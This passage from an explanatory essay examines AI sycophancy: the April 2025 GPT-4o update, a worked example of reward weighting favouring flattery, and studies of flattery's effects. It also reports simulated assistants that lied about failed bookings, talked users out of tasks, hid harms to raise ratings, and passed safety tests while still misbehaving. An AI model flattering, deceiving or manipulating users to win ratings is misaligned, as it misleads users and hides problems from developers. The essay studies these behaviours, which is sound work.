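A case involving real users' ratings followed on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

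Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models as adapting their replies to look better to the people judging them instead of making the replies better, which would make sycophancy a form of manipulation.

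OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and being liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

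A small change in the weights can have this effect. Suppose a frank reply earns 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from users, while a flattering reply earns 0.7 from both. If users' ratings have weight $w$, the frank reply earns

$$0.8(1-w)+0.5w = 0.8-0.3w$$

and the flattering reply earns 0.7 whatever the weight. With $w$ at 30%, the frank reply wins by 0.71 to 0.70. At 40% it loses by 0.68 to 0.70, so training now favours flattery even though the main reward still prefers frankness.

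OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it followed the small group of users who tried the update and liked it. It therefore selected the flattering version based on how it affected users, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

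OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback. This could discourage flattery that people come to regret, but an assistant rewarded for how satisfied people are next month also has an incentive to influence what will satisfy them.

### What flattery does to people

Sycophancy appears in many leading models, not just in one faulty update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether they were at fault. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases, though some of those replies may reflect honest disagreement with the voters rather than flattery. In the version published in *Science*,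 Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) also report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed what they had done or did not. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who judged the two versions by ratings or return visits would therefore choose the flattering one, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

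Longer use has produced smaller effects. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report a three-week study of 1,364 people, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. Those with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. People in the sycophantic group were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. But they didn't spend less time with other people, and the researchers found no effect on intellectual humility.

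In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make participants blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral AI did. This is less alarming than Cheng and colleagues' results, but the comparison groups may explain part of the difference. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments compared flattery with a reply saying the person was in the wrong, rather than with a neutral reply, so some of the gap it found could come from the effect of criticism.

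All these experiments assigned people a model that researchers had made sycophantic, so they measure the effects of flattery, not how often assistants flatter people. But they help fill a gap in the 2024 simulations, where researchers had to assume that some users would reward bad behaviour. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Mild flattery can appeal to a majority, but this doesn't show that most people would reward an assistant for encouraging them to steal.

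### Influence without a plan

The classic worry about oracles is that a system might use its answers to pursue its own goals, but in the persuasion experiments, researchers gave the models their goals. Similarly, an assistant that a company uses to win votes or sell supplements may do a great deal of harm, but it is doing what its operator wants. Still, the experiments suggest that a system with its own reasons to influence people would already have considerable means to do so.

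Flattery comes from the assistant's training rather than an operator's request, and it doesn't require a plan. If users like agreeable replies, training makes such replies more common, whether or not the model represents the user's reaction. A model with this habit might flatter a user even with the information that nobody would read the reply, so asking whether it would answer differently without a reader can miss the problem. A better question is whether training would have produced the same habit if nobody's reaction had counted.

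Flattery also tends to make people more certain of what they already believe. An oracle seeking more computers would have to persuade its owners of something new, and it wouldn't learn to do that by learning to agree with them.

The failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulations come closer to the classic worry. The assistant talked users out of a trip and so avoided a task it was going to fail, much as a ministry's oracle might steer officials away from hard questions about railways. In another setting, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action because users who took that action gave better ratings afterwards. Both behaviours raised the assistant's reward by changing what users did. However, they developed in simulations with very short conversations and only helped to raise the next rating.

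The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often described deceiving users for their own benefit. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so this apparent intent may not be real. Training may have taught the model to produce excuses along with the advice.

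The evidence would be much stronger if an assistant with no instructions to persuade kept steering different people, on different subjects, towards an outcome that benefited the assistant. None of these studies reports such a case, although few of the researchers were looking for one.

### Attempts to reduce manipulation and flattery

Limiting the length and speed of replies has the clearest measured effect. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, it cut the AI's influence by 4.2 points, or about 30%. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned also fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, so the limits made the AI less useful. Labeling messages as AI-written is easier, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

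Williams and colleagues tried to repair the training by mixing standard examples of safe behaviour into the data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the assistant's harmful behaviour declined little. Its scores on safety tests did improve, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the problem was under control.

They also used another language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before the assistant was trained on them. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking simulation, the assistant trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings but became more likely to talk users out of travelling. The filter could detect lies but was much worse at detecting discouraging remarks, such as one about the weather in New York.

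Developers can make an assistant less sycophantic, as Ibrahim and colleagues did just by changing its instructions. OpenAI responded to the April 2025 episode by promising users more ways to choose ChatGPT's personality. That would let people who want frank advice ask for it, but the choices in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment suggest that many would choose flattery.

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks and block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials went well. These changes address the mistake it made in April, but OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts how much they reduced sycophancy.

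Anthropic has published figures on sycophancy in its own assistant, Claude, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These figures can't be compared directly with the 51% from the Reddit posts, because Anthropic used a different test on different conversations. We also can't tell from them whether Claude has improved without an earlier figure from the same classifier. Questions about relationships and spirituality rarely have a right answer that a machine can look up, so developers would find it hard to replace human approval with a score for accuracy.
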